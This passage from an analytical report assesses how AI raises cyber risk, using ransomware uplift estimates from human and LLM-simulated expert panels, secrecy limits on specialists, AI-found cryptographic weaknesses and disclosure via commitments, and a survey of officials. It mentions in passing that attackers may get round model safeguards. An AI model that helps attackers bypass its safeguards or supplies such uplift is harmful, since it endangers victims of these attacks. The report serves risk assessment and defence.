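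The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, which they ordered by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench consists of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no natural order of difficulty, so a language model ranked the tasks and an expert checked part of the ranking.

Some benchmark tasks match their factors more closely than others. Finding a flaw in real software is close to what a gang does to get into a system. BountyBench is a much looser match for the number of gangs, but the researchers chose it because they expected more gangs to try if the early steps became easier. Neither benchmark has a task like negotiating a ransom. The researchers used Cybench for that because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but conceded that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

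Real models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, as the AI described in the experts' answers does. In the best BountyBench result that the researchers knew of, a model found five flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 by difficulty. The researchers added up these ranks to get 113, and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105.

The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting experts they could reach rather than selecting them at random. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. The IDEA protocol had two rounds, and in each one every expert answered 50 questions, five tasks for each of ten factors, and gave a written reason for every answer. People with strong forecasting records led the discussion between rounds. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

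### What the experts disagreed about

On the number of gangs, some specialists argued that the main barrier for newcomers is getting an operator to accept them, not skill. One well-known operator demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to do without an operator by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries where the law is weak. The first group replied that victims pay gangs that have a reputation. Some pointed out that the number could rise without any newcomers if more of the 200 existing groups began targeting small firms.

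The paper gives uplifted values in tables only for a simulated panel of language models playing experts, and shows the human panel's totals in charts. For the simulated panel, the most likely number of gangs rises from 10 to 12 (range 4 to 58) with the best AI of October 2025, and to about 18 (range 5 to 64) with an AI that can do every task in the benchmarks. If nothing else changed, annual damage would rise from $102 million to about $122 million with 12 gangs and about $180 million with 18.

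Other factors change too, so the researchers combined them by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, using only one expert's estimates in each run.

For the simulated panel, the most likely total with the AI of October 2025 is $103 million a year, with a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With the stronger AI, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $1 million difference between the first total and the $102 million baseline doesn't show how much AI adds, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher.

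The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Most of the gap comes from quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated panel's estimates were up to 70% lower. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average.

The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities, unlike quantities such as the number of gangs, have an upper limit of 100%. That limit also restricts how much of the total increase in damage can come from a higher chance of success. The experts reconsidered five of the nine uncertain technical steps. If AI made all five certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 6.4% to about 59%, a ninefold increase. Any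 larger increase in damage has to come from more gangs, more attempts or costlier attacks, which the panel knew least about.

Technical skill was not enough to answer these questions. The experts agreed that AI could greatly reduce the time a gang spends finding flaws and writing exploits, but did not know whether gangs would want the attention that more attacks would bring. The probability that a victim would pay a ransom was among those they disagreed on most. Some thought AI would help gangs find more damaging data and write more persuasively in English. Others replied that payment depends on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outdo an AI.

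Experts agreed more about how much AI would help attackers get into a network than about how much it would help them move from one machine to others. Most thought that an AI limited to the easier tasks of getting in would hardly help, while one that could do the hardest might bring success close to 100%. Opinions on moving between machines were far apart. An AI that can keep trying for hours might find a way through, or its failed attempts might set off an alarm.

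Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as people might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but an expert who knows something the others don't would also be far from the average and confident. Some other answers are harder to justify. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of AI. Fatigue may explain these answers, since the experts had 50 questions to answer.

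### The other eight scenarios

The uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios come from five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, and not from a human panel. Each copy was given a different professional background to imitate. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

The models' estimates imply that the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. A more capable AI raised it further. The results showed no clear pattern by attacker skill, so they don't support the claim that AI mainly helps beginners, or the claim that it mainly helps experts. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change in expected damage. The ransomware scenarios did not clearly show that AI lets gangs move from attacking small firms to attacking large ones.

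In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction is an artefact of how they stated their uncertainty. The simulation calculates the mean of a quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40 has a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10, which cuts the expected damage by about a quarter. The simulated experts often narrowed lopsided baseline ranges in this way, so the result for espionage is poor evidence that AI hinders spies.

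The figures for "current" AI are also more than a year old. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated, the length of cyber task that models can complete has grown about eightfold since then. The results for an AI that can do every benchmark task are probably the better guide to the present, although they have the widest ranges.

All the totals could be too high, because the model assumes that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, either by getting round its safeguards or by using an open-weight model, and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. The model also leaves out entirely new kinds of attack and handles rare disasters badly, which could make the totals too low. Murray and colleagues recommend using the numbers to compare risks, but advise against basing decisions on the exact values. Even the comparisons need care because of the artefact in the espionage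 result.

### Fifty small questions or one large one

Multiplying many small estimates may be no more accurate than asking experts directly for the total, because the errors multiply too. Experts who share an exaggerated idea of what AI can do will consistently estimate too high. If they overestimate each of nine steps by 10%, the product will be about 2.4 times the correct value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is closer to 30%.

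The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues includes some arguments against its own approach, which models an attack as explicit steps and combines experts' answers about each one. Such a model leaves out some routes into a network, whereas an expert who is asked whether a state's hackers will get in can draw on experience of how such attempts turn out, without listing every route. Experts may also imagine different methods when answering about separate steps, so the combined figure may describe an attack that nobody had in mind.

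The authors argue that narrow questions give an expert fewer things to keep in mind at once, and that benchmarks measure narrow abilities, which are easier to match to a single step than to a whole attack. Separate estimates also show which step holds attackers back, and so where a defender should spend money. As a compromise, the authors stop dividing when data exist on how often a stage succeeds but not on how it succeeds, or when choosing particular routes would add more error than it removes.

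They also value seeing where people disagree. Two experts who put the annual damage at $100 million and $1 billion have little to discuss until they find that one expects 10 gangs and the other 100. This is a good reason to break up the question even if the total is no more accurate. It doesn't answer the objection about accuracy, which the study could not address because the experts estimated ten other quantities but not the total. Asking for the total as well would have added one question per level of AI, and a large gap between the direct and calculated answers would have been informative, even with no way of knowing which was closer.

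### Panels of language models

A human panel for one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills, so the researchers used simulated experts for the remaining scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz examined whether simulated panels can be trusted. Since nobody knows the true value of most of these risks, they looked for tests that a reliable estimator would have to pass.

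The first was accuracy on questions with known answers, and their panels predicted an AI agent's hidden benchmark score well from other agents' scores. Of the three open-weight models also tried as panellists, two matched the leading commercial models. The third was much less accurate on Cybench, with an average error of nearly 11 percentage points.

The other test was whether the estimates depend on evidence. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the predictions after removing the agents' names, the benchmark's description, or both. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly with the true scores.

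| Benchmark | Correlation with names and descriptions removed | Correlation with everything shown |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The negative values are not very surprising, because a panel that knows nothing about the hidden agent will guess something near the average of the other agents' scores, and that average is lowest when the hidden agent's score is high.

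Almost all the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while the description of the benchmark made little difference. The panels evidently use what they know about particular AI systems. That is a sensible way to predict a benchmark score, but it is less clear that it helps them estimate the number of ransomware gangs, for which there is no list of similar cases with known answers. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that the panels can judge AI models than that they can judge criminal activity.

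Lorenz and Fritz then compared their AI panels with three groups of human experts. One was the ransomware panel. Another had estimated the chance that attackers would successfully develop malware with the help of AI, given a 25% chance without it. The third had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The AI panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended counts, where the humans were also least certain. The AI models' training data ended before the two cyber studies were published, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

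Agreement between the models and the human experts is weaker evidence than accuracy on known answers, and Lorenz and Fritz treat it only as supporting evidence. The experts may be wrong. They have read many of the same threat reports and news stories that the models learned from, so a mistake in those sources could appear in both sets of answers. The two papers are also not fully independent, since Fritz co-wrote the ransomware study.

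Agreement between simulated and human experts can also depend on which humans are chosen. In an earlier test that the methodology paper describes, simulated experts came close to only one of two human groups, so the humans disagreed with each other. The simulated experts in the nine-scenario study sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI than from a weaker one, although they had been told that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. The human totals rose steadily with capability, perhaps because the human experts saw all five tasks side by side.

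A more modest use of the panels is to change an assumption and see which estimates move. This doesn't require the estimates to be right, and a new run costs little. Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study with observations that the original experts could not have seen, and the estimates shifted in response. A human panel could do the same, but somebody would have to reconvene it.

### Whether AI favours attackers

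A model that holds defences fixed can't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Potter and colleagues asked AI and security researchers and practitioners this question in the survey for *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*. The prevailing view was that AI will continue to benefit attackers more, but that the gap will narrow.

The answer is easier to grasp than a table of 50 estimates but harder to interpret. Suppose a respondent expects AI to double the number of attacks and better defences to halve their success rate, so that the number of successful attacks stays the same. The respondent might say that AI favours attackers, because there are more attacks, or that it favours neither side. The nine-scenario study would record the two changes separately.

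The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took another approach in 2026 with a rapid expert consultation, a short assessment meant to inform officials quickly. Bliss and two co-authors wrote it, so it offers the reasoned judgement of three people rather than the range of opinion a survey collects. They found that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI's cyber capabilities. This also affects the survey by Potter and colleagues, because its respondents had no agreed measure on which to base their answers.

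The survey question and the ransomware model would both benefit from better data on how many real attacks succeed, how many fail, and how these numbers change as defenders adopt AI. Murray and colleagues found very little public data on this. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

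## Reaching specialists and working with what they cannot disclose

Murray and colleagues asked their panel about criminals and public benchmarks, which most specialists can discuss freely. Specialists are harder to recruit when their knowledge comes from an intelligence service, a company that sells exploits or an unreleased model. They may risk their jobs, security clearances or colleagues' trust by answering. Most ways of reducing that risk also hide information that readers would need to check the answers.

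### Routes in

Many specialists will talk to a researcher only if a colleague introduces them. The colleague risks their own standing by doing so, as in the "fight clubs" that Sachs described. These introductions also tend to lead to people who think alike. The researcher usually promises not to publish names, so readers see only a description such as "a former intelligence operator" and have to trust that this person exists and did that job. Other researchers cannot repeat the interview.

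A trusted intermediary can hold the names instead. In the 2017 study of exploits, the intermediary was a private group that RAND called BUSBY. Its members dealt only with RAND and stayed anonymous to everyone else, so their main risk was a leak from RAND. The RAND researchers could examine the exploits, but their readers could not, and had no way to judge whether BUSBY's collection resembled anyone else's. If an intermediary passes on answers without the data, even the researcher can't tell what it left out.

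Closed workshops suit officials who may discuss a subject privately but not in public. In March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, met for a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, co-hosted it, presumably making it easier for officials to attend. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants could comment on a draft of the report. Someone who had said too much could ask for a change, though a colleague in the room could still repeat the remark. Much of the report adapts a background paper that participants received beforehand, and its summary combines the discussion with published literature, so readers cannot tell which conclusions came from intelligence officials and which the organisers had already reached.

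The same difficulty affects single remarks. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' account of a July 2025 meeting of about 50 people, includes an unnamed participant's remark that criminals make plenty of money without AI tools. This would be useful evidence if it came from someone who investigates ransomware gangs, but much weaker if it came from a specialist in AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the meeting, and one of its staff wrote a briefing paper for it.

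Workshop reports can also contain plain mistakes. The opening page of the Federation of American Scientists' report on the Capitol meeting describes a different event, a roundtable on AI and biology in June 2025. Readers can spot this error because the executive summary gives the right date and subject, but only the people in the room would know if the note-taker had misunderstood an official's remark about hacking.

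An anonymous poll exposes a specialist less, but in a small community colleagues may still know who gave an answer if the results attribute it to "a government cryptographer in Canada with 20 years' experience". The researcher also cannot tell whether the respondents are experts or whether someone answered twice. A vouching system like the one on the Openwall lists would help. A trusted member could give each colleague a single-use code without recording who received which. The researcher would then know that every answer came from a member, but not which member.

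In this field, a genuine invitation to a paid panel can look like an approach from a foreign intelligence service. These services sometimes pose as consultancies that pay for short reports and then ask for increasingly sensitive material, and security agencies warn their staff about such offers. A specialist who accepts a genuine invitation may also break their employer's rules on outside work. When a commercial firm supplies the panel and withholds the members' names, the researcher has to rely on the firm's vetting.

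In a secondment, an employer lends a specialist to another organisation, often for a year or more. A government hacker on loan to an institute that tests AI can try restricted models and discuss the results with people who hold the same clearance. This gives the specialist more evidence on which to base a judgement than any interview does. The secondment may set back the specialist's career at their original employer, or lead each employer to suspect them of loyalty to the other. Outsiders usually see only the institute's conclusion, so they cannot tell whether the secondee agreed with it.

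### Rules on what specialists may say

Governments classify information by how much damage its release could do. The US levels are confidential, secret and top secret. To see classified information, a person must have a clearance and need the information for their work. Information stays classified after a leak, so a cleared cryptographer may be unable to confirm a newspaper story that others in the field are discussing.

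Many current and former US intelligence employees must also submit writing about their work to the government before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take former CIA officer Frank Snepp's earnings from a book he had published without this review, even though the government did not argue that the book contained secrets. A review can take weeks or months. A Delphi panel with a week between rounds cannot wait that long for each written explanation, so a cautious former officer may decline to take part.

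Non-disclosure agreements are private contracts, such as those penetration testers sign with clients. Exploit sellers sign them with buyers because an exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker learns of the flaw. AI companies use them with people who try a model before its release. If the agreement is itself confidential, a panellist cannot tell the researcher which subjects are off limits, and the researcher may mistake a gap in the panellist's answers for a lack of knowledge.

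Employers' own policies often restrict harmless information too. A bank or an AI lab may require employees to get approval before giving any estimate, because readers might take it for the company's view. Approval is easier to get for an estimate that suits the employer, so the answers that reach the researcher may be biased in the employer's favour even if every respondent is honest.

The Ottawa and Capitol meetings were held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. The rule has no legal force and does not permit anyone to share classified material, so it helps officials who disagree with government policy much more than those whose knowledge is secret.

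### Asking without drawing out secrets

Specialists can answer more freely about a class of targets than about a specific target, and about a hypothetical attacker than about their own employer.

| Question that asks for a secret | Question a specialist may be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Has your service used AI agents to break into hospitals? | If a capable state service used the best public model against 100 hospitals of this kind, how many would it get into? |
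| What did you find when you tested this client? | On what share of the networks you have tested would this published attack have worked? |
| Which encryption method was your briefing about? | What is the chance that the US government will withdraw its approval of this method by the end of 2028? |

The Ottawa workshop's organisers presented scenarios for 2030 and asked what would follow "if they occurred", without addressing how likely they were. Officials could therefore discuss an AI far beyond today's without revealing what their services expect. It also means that the workshop's advice to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people) within five years is not an estimate that it will arrive by then.

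Researchers can also ask for a probability without the reasons behind it. This protects sources and methods, but the probability itself can reveal a secret. Suppose five cryptographers answer the last question in the table, one of them has attended a classified briefing, and the researcher publishes their mean answer, 24%. If the other four compare their answers (5, 5, 10 and 10%), they can work out that the fifth said 5 × 24 − 30 = 90%. Publishing the median, 10%, would have hidden the 90% answer, but it would also have discarded the only informed one. A refusal to answer is also revealing if only briefed people refuse, so a careful researcher lets every panellist skip some questions without explanation.

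For yes-or-no questions about people's own experience, survey researchers sometimes use randomised response. Each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" from any one person proves little. If *p* is the true share of "yes" and *q* the share who say it, then on average

q = 0.5 + 0.5p, and so p = 2q − 1

If 26 of 40 testers say they have seen criminals use AI agents, *q* is 65% and the estimate of *p* is 30%. The margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, twice that of a direct question to the same 40 people. The technique works for surveys of hundreds of people, but it would provide almost no information with a panel of nine.

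When specialists withhold their reasons, panellists lose the exchange of reasons that helped most in Rowe and Wright's experiment. The researcher cannot tell whether two analysts who agree have read the same secret report or have separate evidence, and may not notice when a specialist has misread the question. An answer may also go out of date without the researcher knowing, for example if it depended on a flaw that the software's maker has since fixed.

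Experts can often describe their evidence without revealing it. They may be free to say whether it is first-hand, how old it is, and what public event would change their mind. Asking for two probabilities, one based on public information and one on everything the expert knows, is risky because the gap between them would show which way the secret evidence points. It is safer to convene a panel whose members and facilitator all hold the same clearance. They can then discuss their reasons and release only their numerical estimates, although the public has to take the result on trust.

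### Specialists without the strongest models

Some experts are free to speak but have never used the model in question. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. Experts outside that group would have been judging a weaker version.

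Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' July meeting described the flow of information from AI companies to government as voluntary and episodic, which left policymakers dependent on what the companies chose to disclose. Government testing has grown since then, but companies still decide when outsiders first see an unreleased model.

Early access to a model usually comes with conditions. A company might ask to read a tester's findings before publication, forbid discussion of certain abilities, or keep the right to end access. Even without a formal ban on criticism, a tester who wants to see the next model has a reason to be tactful. Because the experts who know the most cannot speak freely, most public quotations will come from those who can but have seen less.

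A researcher can at least record which model each panellist used, when, with what safeguards and under what terms. Panellists do not need access to a model if the question specifies what the AI can do, as Murray and colleagues' questions did. They can then judge what would follow from that capability, but someone with access still has to establish whether a real model has it.

### Lattices: a finding that outsiders could check

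In November and December 2026, AI companies disclosed two sets of discoveries in cryptography within a week of each other, one with full details and the other with almost none.

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without prior contact. A large quantum computer could break the methods in common use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved post-quantum replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

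On November 30 Anthropic published a set of mathematical results on lattices that one of its internal models had found. It had shared them two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. The main result is a quantum attack whose running time grows much more slowly than experts had expected. For *k* blocks of size *n*, the number of steps is about

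n^(poly(k) × log n)

where poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the number of blocks. Leaving that factor out and using logarithms to base 2, blocks of size 256 give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps. Doubling the block size raises this only to 2⁸¹, whereas a cost of 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². This sounds alarming for systems that use blocks of size 256, as ML-KEM does.

If the omitted factor in the exponent were 16, the 2⁶⁴ steps would become 2¹⁰²⁴, far more than any conceivable computer could perform. The reviewers, who used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computation it requires, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way. Older attacks need much less computation, though they are also impractical. The new attack gains its advantage as the blocks grow, but the standards reach higher security levels by adding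 blocks of the same size.

The computer program Lean had checked the proofs, so the experts mostly had to judge what a correct theorem meant for real systems. They advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the methods now in use. They also expected others to improve the attack, and recommended that standards bodies approve more systems with different mathematical foundations.

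Other specialists could check this judgement. Within a day, Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concluded that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026) announced on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Anyone with the training can read the papers and repeat the estimate, so the conclusion does not depend on any one reviewer's standing.

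One part of the assessment rested on Anthropic's word. The company told the reviewers that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. The reviewers treated this as meaningful evidence that lattices without that structure are secure. But a failed search is informative only if it was thorough, and a published theorem doesn't show what else a model tried. CIRG therefore urged AI labs to report what they attempted, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each.

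### A finding with no published method

On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that, in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. The two messages are compatible if the flaw is serious but hard to exploit, or if replacing the affected systems takes years, but the agencies did not say which was the case.

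Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He expected the threat to remain a national security matter, beyond the reach of criminals. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

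The British agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin does not report whether the agency's own mathematicians checked the result. If they did, its confirmation is a second opinion, but if the agency relied on the American assessment, its confirmation adds little to the American one.

In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Two independent discoveries would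 be strong evidence if both labs had found the same flaw, but the statement does not make clear whether they did.

The companies' own plans may be better evidence than their assurances. Both companies moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, even though doing so costs money and disrupts other work. Together with the British confirmation, this makes it very likely that the discovery is real. It is much weaker evidence of how bad the discovery is, since a company might hurry to protect its reputation or please the government.

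Outside specialists tried to fill in the rest. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal" that he could not fully explain. In a post preserved in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main kinds of public-key encryption on the web, were affected. Soon afterwards he backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, calls "not very clear".

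Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, had no briefing, so he worked from the text of the NSA's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He took the source of the news as a sign that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A quantum attack would not be a significant threat without progress in building quantum computers, and the agencies had mentioned none. His reasoning is careful, but the NSA's list covered methods that the agency had not approved for government use, so the list may partly reflect older policy.

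So Prince and Valsorda gave different advice to an organisation that relies on RSA, and neither could settle the matter by showing the mathematics. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets by the end of the week.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) blames the shortage of reliable information. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they speak. NIST's statement of confidence appears to cover only the published lattice work. Soghoian worries that fear will push organisations to rush an upgrade, which could take down important systems. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk.

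The argument for not naming the algorithm is that attackers would know where to look, and that knowing a flaw exists makes searching for it more worthwhile. This argument weakened once Valsorda published a plausible guess on the day of the warning. An attacker could act on the guess with little to lose, but a hospital or a bank needs more certainty before it replaces its systems. Keeping the method secret is easier to defend, because nobody outside has shown any sign of reconstructing it.

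Answers from a panel of cryptographers that week would have been hard to interpret. Members who had been briefed could not have explained their answers, and the others had all read the same advisory and, in many cases, one another's posts.

### Whether to slow the research

The NSA's response may leave fewer people able to assess such findings in public. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on December 6 that the agency had already shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at results. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the rules are still under consideration and might limit what commercial users of AI can do in this area. The labs are already adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

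Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, argued that week against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway and nobody can assume the knowledge will stay inside one country or a few companies. She still favours careful disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their joint statement, and they have an obvious interest in promoting it.

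The strength of the argument depends on how far behind the adversaries are. If another country's researchers would find the same weakness within months, a pause mainly deprives defenders of warning. If they are years behind and learn partly from Western work, a pause could allow time to replace vulnerable systems, at least while the findings stay secret. The people best placed to estimate the gap work in intelligence services and the leading labs, and few of them can publish their reasons. Cryptographers also gain confidence in a system when attacks on it fail, and a pause would stop those attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI make this point in their statement too.

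### Vouching for a secret

The usual way to support a secret finding is to show it to a reviewer with a clearance. Whitehouse in effect gave the public a one-word review of this kind, "valid". A reviewer could say more without revealing the method. Several reviewers could publish the questions they will answer before they see the evidence: whether the attack works on systems in use, what it would cost, to the nearest power of ten, and who has checked it. Each would then answer separately, with any disagreement on the record. The public would still have to trust the choice of reviewers, which is a serious difficulty if the NSA chooses them, because by Soghoian's account much of the cryptography community regards the agency as hostile.

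Sometimes the discoverer can demonstrate an attack without explaining it. An outsider creates a new key, keeps the secret half, and asks the discoverer to forge a signature on a message of the outsider's choice. A valid forgery shows that the attack works, and checking it takes a fraction of a second. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, that would have suited this test. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), so anyone with the code can check it.

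The test fails for attacks that are better than earlier ones but still too slow to run. The same Anthropic research included one such attack, against a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. A machine-checked proof can establish that such an attack would work, but experts still need to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. A demonstration also reveals which algorithm is weak, and the labs and agencies have refused to disclose that for the December findings.

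A cryptographic commitment hides even that. The discoverer writes up the finding as a document *m*, picks a long random number *r*, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from *c* to the document, and the discoverer cannot later produce a different document that gives the same *c*. When secrecy ends, the discoverer releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash. If the document is short, the random number stops an outsider from hashing "P-256 is broken", "RSA is broken" and a few hundred similar sentences until one matches.

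A hash commitment can later prove that a document existed by a certain date. While the document stays sealed, the commitment doesn't show whether the finding is true, because a false document can be hashed as easily as a correct one. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI contains no such commitment, so if the details come out in 2030, outsiders will depend on the companies and the government for the order of events. One of Soghoian's questions, whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, depends on that order.

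Delayed disclosure lets everyone check the finding eventually, and it works best when the delay is short and fixed in advance. The Openwall lists allow at most 14 days, and the cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers had the same limit. Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography need much longer, because organisations will be replacing the affected systems for years. Disclosure would still do some harm after that, because adversaries, the NSA warns, are already storing encrypted data to read later. A government could reasonably keep a method secret until most of that data has lost its value, but without a deadline or an outside body to review the delay, it may never disclose the method.

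These methods work better together. A discoverer could publish a commitment now, let cleared reviewers confirm that the sealed document contains a working attack, and set a date for either opening it or explaining why it remains sealed. The reviewers would then know that the public could later check their judgement.

Expert panels could use the same procedure. Suppose an intelligence service asks 20 cleared analysts for the probabilities of 50 events, such as a foreign service using AI agents to shut down a power station by the end of 2028. It could publish a single commitment to the whole list and open it in 2029. Outsiders would learn nothing until then, when they could calculate each analyst's Brier score. Because the commitment would cover all 50 questions, the service couldn't reveal only its successes. It would still have to leave out events that remain secret, which in espionage may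 be most of the interesting ones.

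## How national security practitioners' forecasts compare with other groups'

Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked 111 people, most of them current or former US officials, more than 70 questions about AI and national security. IST ran the survey because it knew of no public data on what the national security community expects from AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Co-author Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that her institute had found this community "very difficult to reach" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

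### Who answered

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. About a third of the invitations led to a completed survey, and IST paid $150 for each one. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online. IST kept individual answers confidential and published only totals and unattributed quotations.

Of the 111 respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The group included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Respondents could name more than one area of expertise, and 55% named technology or technology policy, 35% defence and 28% diplomacy. Cybersecurity and intelligence were each named by 16%, or fewer than 20 people. The sample therefore probably contains more people who make policy on hacking and espionage than people who carry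 them out. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results apply to officials who follow AI closely, not to the typical officer or analyst.

The Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in July 2025, supported the survey as a partner. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions. But the survey's questions fit the partner's concerns, since the project's aim from the start was to learn how officials weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits.

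Respondents worried most that adversaries would misuse AI, for example to make cyber or biological weapons, and 72% ranked such misuse among the top three threats to US security. They saw the greatest benefits in cybersecurity (78%) and intelligence analysis (73%). In war, they were most concerned that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. Almost all (96%) said only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

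Forty-two people took part in an optional section on cybersecurity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as mostly cybersecurity experts, which is hard to reconcile with the fewer than 20 people in the whole sample who named cybersecurity as their expertise. Of those who answered, 92% said AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% said agents could match human experts on specific tasks.

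Published tests from the same spring support these officials' estimates of what AI can do now. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in one of its test sets, which take a human expert between 8 and 12 hours.

### What "63% by 2032" means

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. They asked each respondent to name the years by which such a system would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

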